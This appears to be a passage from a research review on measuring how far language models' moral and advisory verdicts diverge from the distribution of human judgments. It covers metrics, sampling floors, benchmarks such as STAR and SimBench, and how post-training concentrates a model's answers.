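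In the *soft-label* task, a system predicts the share of annotators who chose each label. Earlier editions scored this with cross-entropy, whose lowest possible value depends on how divided people are. The 2025 organizers replaced it with distances that are zero for a perfect prediction, using Wasserstein distance for ratings and *Manhattan distance* for unordered labels. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences in shares, or twice the total variation distance. In the *perspectivist* task, a system predicts the label each annotator chose. The score is the share of wrong predictions or, for ratings, the average error divided by the range of the scale.

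On the 70–30 item, predicting the majority label for everyone gives a Manhattan distance of 0.60 and an error rate of 0.30. Assigning labels at random in the right proportions gives a distance of 0 and an error rate of 0.42. A system that could identify which people hold the minority view would score zero on both measures. The human ceiling of 70 percent therefore applies only to predictors that can't distinguish between people.

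The overall winner, Opt-ICL, showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Leonardelli and colleagues report that these examples greatly improved the model's predictions, while demographic details had a negligible effect. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the system would predict the labels of new annotators.

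How another entry compared with simple baselines depended on the task. On the irony data, the BoN Appetit team had a Manhattan distance of 0.466, better than the 0.518 from always predicting the most frequent distribution. But the team mispredicted 41 percent of individual labels, while always predicting the most frequent label got only 32 percent wrong.

Wasserstein distances from different rating scales aren't directly comparable. The best scores were 0.746 on the six-point sarcasm scale and 0.983 on the eleven-point paraphrase scale. Dividing each by the largest possible distance, 5 and 10, gives 0.15 and 0.10, so the paraphrase distance is smaller relative to its scale.

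### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues measured the gap for moral verdicts. They collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 replies, keeping only verdicts that the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong. They were concerned that models tend to side with whoever tells the story and may have seen the posts in training. So they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical language, then asked it three times whether the result still resembled forum content. Only 7.2 percent passed all three checks, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma.

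Retelling the posts reduced the bias towards narrators. When more than 90 percent of readers condemned the narrator, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between models and people was above 0.35 for the original posts and 0.14 for the retellings. When more than 90 percent supported the narrator, the divergence was 0.12 for both.

Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers also tried a panel, which drew each verdict from a randomly chosen model, and two kinds of persona. One kind gave the model an age and gender sampled from what forum users had disclosed. The other gave it scores for age, gender and political leaning, inferred from the commenters' activity in other Reddit communities. The table shows the average absolute difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and people's.

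| Source of verdicts | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini) | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Claude models (Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5) | 0.34 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Four other models | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Personas with disclosed traits | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Personas with inferred traits | 0.33 | 0.27 |

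The paper's main text summarizes the temperature 1 results as 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. The Claude figure is slightly lower than any in the paper's appendix. Neither kind of persona did better than the OpenAI models' ordinary answers, so this sort of role play didn't close the gap.

The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew as people became more divided. On dilemmas with a consensus level near 0.5, the gap reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Even the best models often gave one verdict almost every time on these dilemmas. According to the preprint by Russo and colleagues, that verdict was usually "acceptable".

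Two simple strategies provide baselines for the average gaps. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas in each of five bands of consensus, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, the average consensus level is 0.75, and always giving the majority verdict would produce an average gap of 0.25. Tossing a coin for every verdict would produce about 0.26. The best single models therefore did little better on average than a strategy that ignores the dilemma. However, the models did best where people agree, which is where coin tosses would do worst, so they aren't choosing verdicts at random. This pattern can't be seen in an overall average, so the results for each band are more informative.

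At temperature 0, a model nearly always repeats the same verdict, so its average gap can't be much below 0.25 even if it always sides with the majority. GPT-4o-mini's gap at this setting is 0.34, of which about 0.25 comes from the lack of spread and 0.09 from siding with the minority.

Arithmetic guarantees some of the panel's advantage. When one model is too lenient on a dilemma and another too harsh, their errors partly cancel, so apart from sampling noise a panel's gap can't exceed the average gap of its members. At temperature 1 that average was 0.29. The panel's gap was 0.22, which is much smaller than the average but only 0.01 smaller than o1's alone.

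### How far apart two groups of people would be

Even a second group of people wouldn't match the first exactly. As *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out, a distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline here is the *sampling floor*, the average gap that would arise from small samples alone. If a share *p* of the population finds an act acceptable and two groups of *n* people judge it, their shares will differ on average by about

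√(4*p*(1 − *p*) / π*n*).

For an evenly split population and 32 people in each group, the floor is 0.10. The same floor applies to a model that gives 32 answers with probabilities that exactly match the population's shares. A model that states those shares exactly has a lower floor because only the human sample is noisy.

| Population split | Model states exact shares | Second group of 32 people | Model always gives one majority verdict |
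|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The first row has no majority, and either fixed verdict is off by 0.50. The floor for a second group of people averages about 0.08 over the five bands of the Moral Dilemma Dataset. The panel's 0.22 is well above that, as is its 0.30 on the most divided dilemmas, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. But on near-unanimous dilemmas, a model that always gives the majority verdict is hard to distinguish from a second group of people.

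With fewer judges, noise can account for most of a score. The irony dataset in the shared task has about five annotators per item. On items that split people 70 to 30, a perfect predictor would average a Manhattan distance of about 0.35 from five people's labels. The winning score was 0.42 over all items, so it may be closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

Two studies that also measured the distance between people show that similar distances between models and people can have opposite meanings. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, found an average total variation distance of 0.561 between the model Qwen and people, but a distance of only 0.098 between two matched human samples. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a group of models was 0.49 from the human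 labels, but people were 0.45 from one another. Most of that 0.49 comes from human disagreement and small samples.

The ratio of a gap to the floor also depends on the measure. In the housing study, the model's distance from people was about 6 times the human one on total variation, 5 times on Wasserstein distance and 28 times on Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.249 against 0.009). The last ratio is much larger because Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. Taking square roots reduces it to about 5.

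### Values and value profiles

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used a language model to extract values such as autonomy and care from the explanations, then sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten accounted for 81.6 percent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

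This doesn't show that a narrow set of values causes the narrow spread of verdicts. The prompt told models to give their verdict before a "concise explanation", so the written explanation came too late to influence the verdict. Forum users could also write as much as they liked, in their own way.

To widen the range of verdicts, the researchers developed *Dynamic Moral Profiling*. The method first estimates how often people mention each value in dilemmas on a given topic. For each verdict, it then draws a profile of a few weighted values and prompts the model to judge by that profile. The profiles contain no information about how people voted. A setting called α controls how closely the estimates for each topic follow those for the whole dataset.

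The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, a reported improvement of 64.3 percent. These rounded figures give 63.6 percent, and rounding probably explains the difference. The improvement is measured against the panel of models, not against a single model without a profile. The method also raised value diversity. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement, which suggests that mentioning values in the prompt isn't enough.

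However, a second group of readers would also have a gap of about 8 points. It would be surprising if a model could match that using only a dilemma's text and the values people usually mention on its topic. The fall from 31 points to 5 for the most divided dilemmas is even harder to accept. If a model gives 32 independent answers, its share will miss an evenly split target by about 7 points on average, even when its underlying probability is exactly right. Pooling answers from several runs before measuring the gap could reduce this error, but the paper doesn't describe doing that.

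The result also depends on α. The gap was 8.0 points when α was 10, but 13.7 when it was 5 and 11.6 when it was 20. Choosing the best α on the same dilemmas used to measure the gap makes the method look better than it would on new ones. A more useful estimate comes from 300 dilemmas that the researchers hadn't used to build the list of values. On those, the gap still fell by 54.2 percent, from 24 points to 11.

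Most users see one answer rather than 32, so Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single explanation. A hundred people each compared five merged explanations with ordinary ones. They rated the merged explanations 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting more perspectives, but preferred them overall in only 51.6 percent of cases. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant (p = 0.032), but a simple binomial test on 500 comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.5, so there is little evidence that people preferred either kind.

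### Whose verdicts the forum records

The human distributions come from people who chose to read a story and comment on it. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) notes that 44 percent of Reddit users are between 18 and 29. It also found that a representative sample of 510 Americans reported similar kinds of dilemmas. This supports using the forum's stories as examples of everyday moral problems, but it doesn't show that the forum's readers divide over them as the wider population would.

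Commenters can also see what others have written. According to *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics for 2022 and 2023, the comment that ends up at the top appears after 14.5 minutes on average, and the forum waits 18 hours to count the verdicts. Many people could therefore have read that comment before giving their own verdict.

Seeing how other people's verdicts divided can change people's minds. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,159 people judged dilemmas from the forum and some then saw how its users had divided. Among those who saw the split, 15.9 percent of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group. Judgments weakened 27.3 percent of the time among people who learned they were in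 the minority, and 7.9 percent among those in the majority.

If the same thing happens on the forum, its tallies will be too lopsided, and a model that gives only the majority verdict will seem closer to people than it should. Chen and colleagues counted verdicts in comments instead of upvotes, which they say tend to favor the majority. Russo and colleagues also counted comments, but counting comments doesn't help if the commenters had read one another's verdicts first.

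The rewriting creates a different problem, because people judged the original posts while the models judged the retellings. To check that the retellings kept the meaning, the researchers asked people factual questions about one version or the other. Between 86 and 92 percent of the answers about retellings matched the most common answer about the originals. This check only tests whether readers understood the same events, and they could still reach different verdicts on the two versions.

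In one of the paper's examples, a 20-year-old supervisor disciplines her younger sister, a new cashier, for breaking a rule she didn't know about. The retelling leaves out which sister had asked the forum for its opinion. The model's instructions are to judge "the main actor", so it might judge the cashier when the commenters had judged the supervisor, or the other way round. Such errors would widen the gap without any difference in moral judgment. The 7.2 percent of retellings that passed the filter may also differ from most posts on the forum.

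It is unclear which verdict was more common. In the published paper, 63 percent of comments condemn the narrator and 27 percent do not, while the preprint reverses these figures. The preprint seems more likely to be right, since 72 percent of posts in the 2022–2023 statistics ended with a verdict that the narrator was not in the wrong.

### Why temperature is a poor substitute for a population

Raising a model's temperature only flattens the probabilities that the model already has, though researchers often do it to get more varied answers, as if each answer came from a different person. If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1. Temperature *T* raises these odds to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature of 2 still leaves a probability of 0.91. Reaching 0.70 would take a temperature of about 5.4, which would also reduce the probability to 0.70 on every other item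 where the model started at 0.99, including those on which people are unanimous.

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's answers to questions about the meaning of sentences hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for assistant models, but their answers remained much more alike than those of base models. *CogGym* (2026) found the same lack of variety in repeated answers from a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most of the paper's experiments, the model came closer to the distribution of people's answers by forecasting it than by answering repeatedly.

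Matching the amount of variation wouldn't be enough anyway. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) divides the variance of people's answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages

The retest studies of moral judgment measured variation within each person. Variation between people reflects lasting differences, such as a tendency to put family obligations first, so someone who condemns the refusal to babysit may also condemn a refusal to lend a brother money. A model that answers "wrong" at random 30 percent of the time on each question can match people's distribution on both items exactly, but its answers to the two will be unrelated. The distances in this section would not reveal this difference, because they compare one item at a time. To detect it, researchers would have to record how the same people, and the same simulated people,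 judge many items.

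## Why models give one verdict where people divide

The models that Russo and colleagues tested often repeated one verdict almost every time on the dilemmas that divided people most. A larger study found the same pattern in everyday advice, and that models from different companies tend to favour the same answer. The main proposed explanation is that post-training rewards a single preferred answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it first appears.

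### STAR's everyday choices

To build a test called STAR (Situational Testing of Advisory Recommendations), Taubenfeld and colleagues reworded 155 statements from psychological questionnaires as recommendations. One was that someone who is upset with another person should try to see that person's side. For each recommendation, a language model wrote 16 scenarios, each a short request for advice with one course of action that followed the recommendation and one that went against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. Ten people from a pool of 550, mostly American or British, then said which action was preferable in each scenario. Twenty-five models answered each scenario 20 times.

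The scenarios cover empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, so they concern social conduct in general, not only morality. In one, a person has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings, which is mostly a question of prudence. In another, a manager wonders whether to tell a panicked team about their own fear of layoffs, which is closer to a moral choice.

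STAR measures agreement as the share of answers that favour the more common action, which is the same as the consensus level. In scenarios where the ten people split evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed more than 91 percent of the time on average. The distributional gap was therefore about 41 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Small samples explain little of this, since 20 coin tosses would agree only 59 percent of the time on average. Some of the scenarios are probably less divisive than they look, because a population split 70 to 30 produces an evenly split panel of ten about 10 percent of the time. But a model that perfectly matched a 70–30 population would still have an agreement far below 91 percent.

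Without the instruction to commit to one action, most models often replied that both options were possible, so the results describe what models recommend to a user who insists on a clear answer. The instruction doesn't require a model to choose the same action all 20 times. People could also answer "about the same", which they did 7 percent of the time, and the researchers counted each of these answers as half a vote for either action.

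Where people agreed, some of the leading models favored the opposite choice in 15 to 20 percent of scenarios. The large models did worst when only eight of the ten people agreed, and at that level many models with fewer than 25 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did little better than chance. Unrepresentative panels can't explain much of this disagreement. If all population splits were equally common, only about 3 percent of panels that divided eight to two would have a majority that differed from the population's. All ten people would have let the Iceland offer go, but Grok 4 recommended booking it. Nine in ten thought the manager should hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

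Asking a model about its own tendencies doesn't reveal these leanings. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios where people were divided.

### Models from different companies

Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten large models to see whether users could find other views by switching assistants. Where people split evenly, an average of more than 83 percent of the ten answers fell on the same side. If each model had a fixed answer that was equally likely to be either side, the figure would have been about 62 percent. Two companies had more than one model in the group, but the results were similar with one model from each of eight developers.

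Older models differed more from one another. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, two or three times each. Each model was fairly consistent across repeats, but different models seldom agreed. In one post, the writer had refused to buy emergency contraception for an anxious 18-year-old sister. Two models blamed the writer, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. The models' combined verdicts came close to the forum's, which couldn't happen if they all made the same mistakes.

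This result doesn't necessarily contradict STAR. The forum posts had five possible verdicts instead of two, which leaves more room for disagreement, and the seven models included GPT-3.5 and three small open models. Companies' models may also have become more alike since then, but nobody seems to have tested older and newer models on the same items. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that companies' models differ systematically in how much weight they give different moral concerns, though its author warns that the sample was small.

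Whether models agree "too much" also depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer can change with the choice of models and items, and with how much agreement one would expect from independent models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the comparison behind a well-known claim that models' creative writing is all alike. The original paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues corrected for this. STAR avoids the problem because its people and models answered the same questions.

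Models can also be equally decisive and still disagree with each other. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) had four models play a robot deciding whom to help first. They adapted the scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. They asked each question 100 times for every combination of four languages and four kinds of prompt. All 100 answers were the same in 52.4 percent of the 576 combinations of model, question, language and prompt. The rate ranged from 32.6 percent for Mistral Large to 63.9 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate was 87.5 percent when the choice was between more people and fewer, but 43.8 percent when it was between young and old.

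These rates make the models' leanings look slightly more fixed than they are, because Ng and Kasneci used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely. A model that would choose one person 97 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would have about an even chance of giving 100 identical answers at 0.7. The models' firm choices also differed from one another. In the American scenarios about social status, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person first about 3 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so about 90 percent.

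Telling the models to reason step by step cut the share of unanimous sets from 59 to 27 percent, but it didn't bring the models' preferences closer to people's. The rank correlation between their preferences and those of the four countries' populations fell from 0.05 to −0.08.

### What training rewards

A base model's training minimizes cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares. If 70 percent of the relevant texts call a refusal to babysit acceptable, the base model should learn to say so 70 percent of the time. Post-training then rewards some answers more than others. Hu and colleagues explain the effect of this change by the two directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With *p* for people's shares and *q* for the model's, they are

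forward: Σ *pⱼ* ln(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)  reverse: Σ *qⱼ* ln(*qⱼ* / *pⱼ*).

The forward direction weights each verdict by how often people give it, so it heavily penalizes a model for leaving one out. The reverse direction uses the model's own frequencies as weights instead, so it doesn't directly penalize the model for never giving a verdict. The table shows both for an item that 70 percent of people find acceptable.

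| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.357 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.204 |

The forward and reverse directions are both zero at 0.70, so a model free to choose any probability would match people exactly under either. The forward direction is usually described as covering all of the options and the reverse as seeking out the most popular one, but the reverse favours a single verdict only when something prevents the model from mixing verdicts. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when a model must pick one component of a mixture, the best choice under the reverse direction is the most common component. In the table, the corresponding comparison is between 0.357 for the more common verdict and 1.204 for the other.

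The stronger explanation is that post-training, in its simplest form, aims for the highest average reward. If "acceptable" gets a reward of 1 and "wrong" gets 0.9, a model that answers "acceptable" with probability *q* gets 0.9 + 0.1*q* on average, which is highest when *q* is 1. Even a tiny difference in reward therefore favours giving one answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

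GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out where the two forces balance. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Differences in reward thus become exponential differences in probability. Suppose the original model answers "acceptable" 70 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the people who rate its answers prefer that verdict. Under the standard assumption that the difference in reward equals the log-odds of the raters' preference, it is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The odds of "acceptable" after training are then (7/3) raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

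| Strength of the penalty, β | Probability of "acceptable" after training |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 |

In this calculation, a 70 percent majority becomes near-certainty even though nobody involved was certain. The calculation is only an illustration, because real raters compare whole replies rather than bare verdicts, but it would account for both patterns in the experiments. If different companies' raters lean slightly the same way, their models will give the same answer. If the raters lean slightly in opposite directions, the models will be equally decisive on opposite sides, like DeepSeek R1 and Gemini in the robot scenarios. When the rewards are equal, the original model's proportions stay the same.

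Changing the reward could prevent this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that the model gives answers in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. That suits a problem with several correct solutions, but it would turn a 70–30 split into 50–50.

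Training on the forward divergence requires samples from the target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes these samples as intractable to obtain in reinforcement learning, but researchers can collect them when the target is the distribution of people's verdicts.

### Testing the explanation with SimBench

Hu and colleagues provide the broadest test. SimBench combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers, from opinion surveys and gambles to moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. They had 45 models predict how people's answers would divide and scored each prediction as

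100 × (1 − model's distance from people / average distance of an even guess from people).

Both distances are total variation distances, and the average covers the whole dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0 on average. If people's answers in a dataset are on average 0.20 from an even split, a model that is off by 0.10 scores 50 and one off by 0.30 scores −50.

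The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the comparison between base and post-trained versions is still informative.

That comparison used 13 pairs of models. Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when people are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly across the options. On the questions with the most agreement, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided (r = −0.94) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, post-training made predictions worse. For a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so the babysitting item would fall in the range where post-training makes predictions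 worse.

This strong correlation holds for averages over groups of questions. Individual questions vary much more. A regression on the dataset, the model and the level of disagreement explained only 17 percent of the variation in distance.

Part of the pattern may also come from base models' poor accuracy. An even guess is off by 0.40 when people split 90 to 10, by 0.20 when they split 70 to 30, and by nothing when they split evenly. Any model whose guesses stay near even will therefore seem to improve as people become more divided. No base model scored above 16, so on average they were only slightly better than an even guess. Some of their advantage on divided questions could come from guessing near even whatever the question, rather than from detecting that people disagree.

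Hu and colleagues tried to separate the harm of post-training from its benefits with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the variety of the model's predictions. Post-training lowered the predictions' normalized entropy by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher. Multiplying the two gives the loss from reduced variety, which they estimate at 1.74 points. Post-training also produced a direct gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

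Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones, so the direct gain includes any benefit of switching methods. That benefit could be large, since token probabilities gave many post-trained models scores far below zero. Had they used token probabilities for both, post-training would probably have looked harmful overall. Stated percentages are also forecasts rather than the models' own verdicts, so SimBench tests the explanation for STAR's results only indirectly.

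Two comparisons within SimBench avoid the change of method. One is between the Llama 3.1 70B base model and Centaur, a version of it trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers read token probabilities from both, and Centaur scored 8.5 against the base model's 1.2. Centaur did better on questions where people were more divided, while ordinary assistants did worse on them. Further training doesn't have to concentrate a model's answers if it teaches the model what many people chose.

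The other comparison follows OLMo 2 through its stages of post-training, all with stated percentages.

| Size of OLMo 2 | After imitating example answers | After training on preferences | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Training on preferences should concentrate a model's answers, yet it raised the overall score at two of the three model sizes. The scores are averages over all questions, so it could still have made predictions worse on questions that divide people. The results suggest that "post-training" is too broad a term for the cause, since its stages can have opposite effects.

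### Size, reasoning and the Moral Machine

Larger models generally predicted people better. Among the Llama 3.1 assistants, scores rose from −0.2 with 8 billion parameters to 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. This growth is roughly *log-linear*, with each tenfold increase in size adding 16 to 18 points. However, Gemma 3 scored no higher with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion. Across eight models, scores also correlated with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94).

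More reasoning before answering made little difference. Increasing o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score by 1.2 points, while letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score by 1.3. A prompt to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes models too rational to predict people's quick, intuitive choices. They didn't test this, but it would fit the robot scenarios, where reasoning made the answers more varied but no closer to people's preferences.

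Even the best models did worse on the Moral Machine's dilemmas than on opinion surveys. One reason may be that models' answers vary too little. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which larger models shared people's overall preferences on these dilemmas but gave the same answer almost every time. The scoring may also contribute, because it divides a model's distance from people's answers by that of an even guess, which magnifies errors in datasets where people are closely divided. In the regression, which accounted for the model and the level of disagreement, distances were about 0.04 smaller on Moral Machine items than on Afrobarometer, a survey on which the best models scored well.

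Models predicted the answers of particular groups less accurately than those of everyone together. Naming a group lowered the five best models' scores by 1 to 5 points on average, and by almost 10 when the group was defined by how religious its members were. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed most, so these losses are probably larger than usual.

### Whether an adviser should sample

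Giving one verdict where people divide is arguably not a fault in an adviser. Someone who asks a friend whether it was wrong to refuse to babysit wants the friend's best judgment, not the opinion of a randomly chosen person. Taubenfeld and colleagues accept this, and say that the ideal behaviour when people disagree remains an open question. Snoswell and colleagues, who would judge models by their reasons, would presumably also see little merit in random advice.

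Individual people are about as consistent as the models. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants made their own usual choice 86 to 88 percent of the time on controversial pairs. The tasks are different, but 91 percent agreement within one model is roughly what one person with a settled view might show. The agreement *between* models is harder to defend this way, because ten people with settled views would still disagree with each other.

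The usual reply is that one model advises millions of people. Suppose a million users ask their friends about the same problem, and people split evenly between two recommendations. About 500,000 users will hear each one. If they all ask a model that gives the same recommendation 91 percent of the time, 910,000 will hear it. If they are divided equally among ten assistants that agree 83 percent of the time, the number only falls to 830,000. Even if each answer is reasonable, together they would push a divided public in one direction.

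Sampling would restore the balance, but two people with the same problem would get opposite advice for no reason. An assistant could instead give its own judgment and say how people divide. For example, it could say that it finds the refusal acceptable but that perhaps three people in ten would not. Both users would then get the same answer and learn that others disagree. This is more informative than listing the arguments for each option, as models often do when nobody forces them to choose, because such a list can look the same whether people split 50 to 50 or 90 to 10.

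However, the assistant would need to know the split. On SimBench's questions about whole populations, the best model's predictions were off by 0.20 on average, so it might report a 70–30 division as 50–50 or 90–10. Chen and colleagues' experiment also showed that people's verdicts can weaken when they learn they are in the minority. An assistant that told millions of users what most people think could therefore also reduce disagreement, even if its figures were correct.

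## Differences that follow a pattern

A model's moral judgments may differ from people's in a way that depends on a feature of the case, such as whether somebody acted or did nothing. Such differences don't average out over many cases or with more answers from the model. If the model differed from people only by chance, it would be too lenient on some cases and too harsh on others, and no feature of the cases would predict which.

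### Testing for a pattern

The usual distances between verdict distributions measure the size of a difference but not its direction. To look for a pattern, researchers can subtract people's share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model's on each item and keep the sign. Suppose the differences on four items are +0.20, −0.15, +0.10 and −0.15 for one model, and +0.20, +0.15, +0.10 and +0.15 for another. Both models are off by 0.15 on average, but the first model's signed differences average zero, while the second model is more lenient than people on all four items. If the differences were due to chance and had a standard deviation of 0.20, their average over 100 items would usually be within 0.04 of zero.

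An average of zero can also hide two opposite patterns. A model might be too lenient towards people who do nothing and too harsh towards people who act. A regression on features of the cases would reveal this:

difference = *a* + *b*₁ × (1 if the person did nothing) + *b*₂ × (1 if family is involved) + error

If *b*₁ is 0.12, the model is 12 percentage points more lenient about doing nothing than about acting, relative to people. Chun's study of hate speech ratings used regressions in a similar way. Features tend to occur together in real stories, and a regression can't separate two features that nearly always coincide. Refusing to babysit, for example, is a way of doing nothing, but it also puts a person's free time ahead of a relative's request.

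Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one feature of a case and asking again. For example, the sister who wants a babysitter could become a neighbour. Acceptance of the refusal might rise from 0.70 to 0.85 among people, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for a model. The model's shift would be 0.13 smaller than people's. Anything that stays the same in both versions cancels out, including the model's general leniency. However, this model started at 0.90 and could rise by 0.10 at most, so its small shift doesn't prove that relationships have no effect on its judgments.

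In all three tests, the number of items limits precision more than the number of answers does. For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers, but the main analyses cover only 18 dilemmas. If an effect varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.30, its average over 18 dilemmas has a standard error of about 0.07, however many times the researcher repeats each question.

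### Separating the verdict from the form of the answer

A pattern in a model's answers may have nothing to do with morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

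Huang's study shows how to separate a model's verdict from such effects. It covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Each dilemma offers a choice between an action with the better overall outcome and one that follows a moral rule.

The method starts by asking the same question in two opposite ways. Suppose a model says "yes" 40 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of the refusal to babysit, and "no" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes the refusal. Both answers favour the refusal. Let *p*₁ be the share of favourable answers when "yes" is the favourable word (0.40) and *p*₂ the share when "no" is (0.90). Then

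stance = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 = 0.30

pull towards "yes" = *p*₁ − *p*₂ = −0.50.

Both run from −1 to 1. The model moderately favours the refusal, but the form of the question strongly biases its answers towards "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model leaned against the refusal.

The pull could come from the word "no" or from its position, since "no" usually comes second. Huang therefore repeated both questions with the options reversed. If the pull towards "yes" is −0.50 when "yes" comes first and −0.30 when "no" comes first, the word accounts for −0.40 (half the sum) and the position for −0.10 (half the difference).

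That still leaves a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, because "yes" always affirms. To measure this preference, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, then independently varied the question, the meaning of each label and the printed order. Negative numbers in the table indicate a preference for "no" or for the option printed last. The position figure for GPT-5.6-Luna is calculated from the other two yes–no figures.

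| Model | Total pull in yes–no questions | Due to the word | Due to the position | Preference for affirming, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

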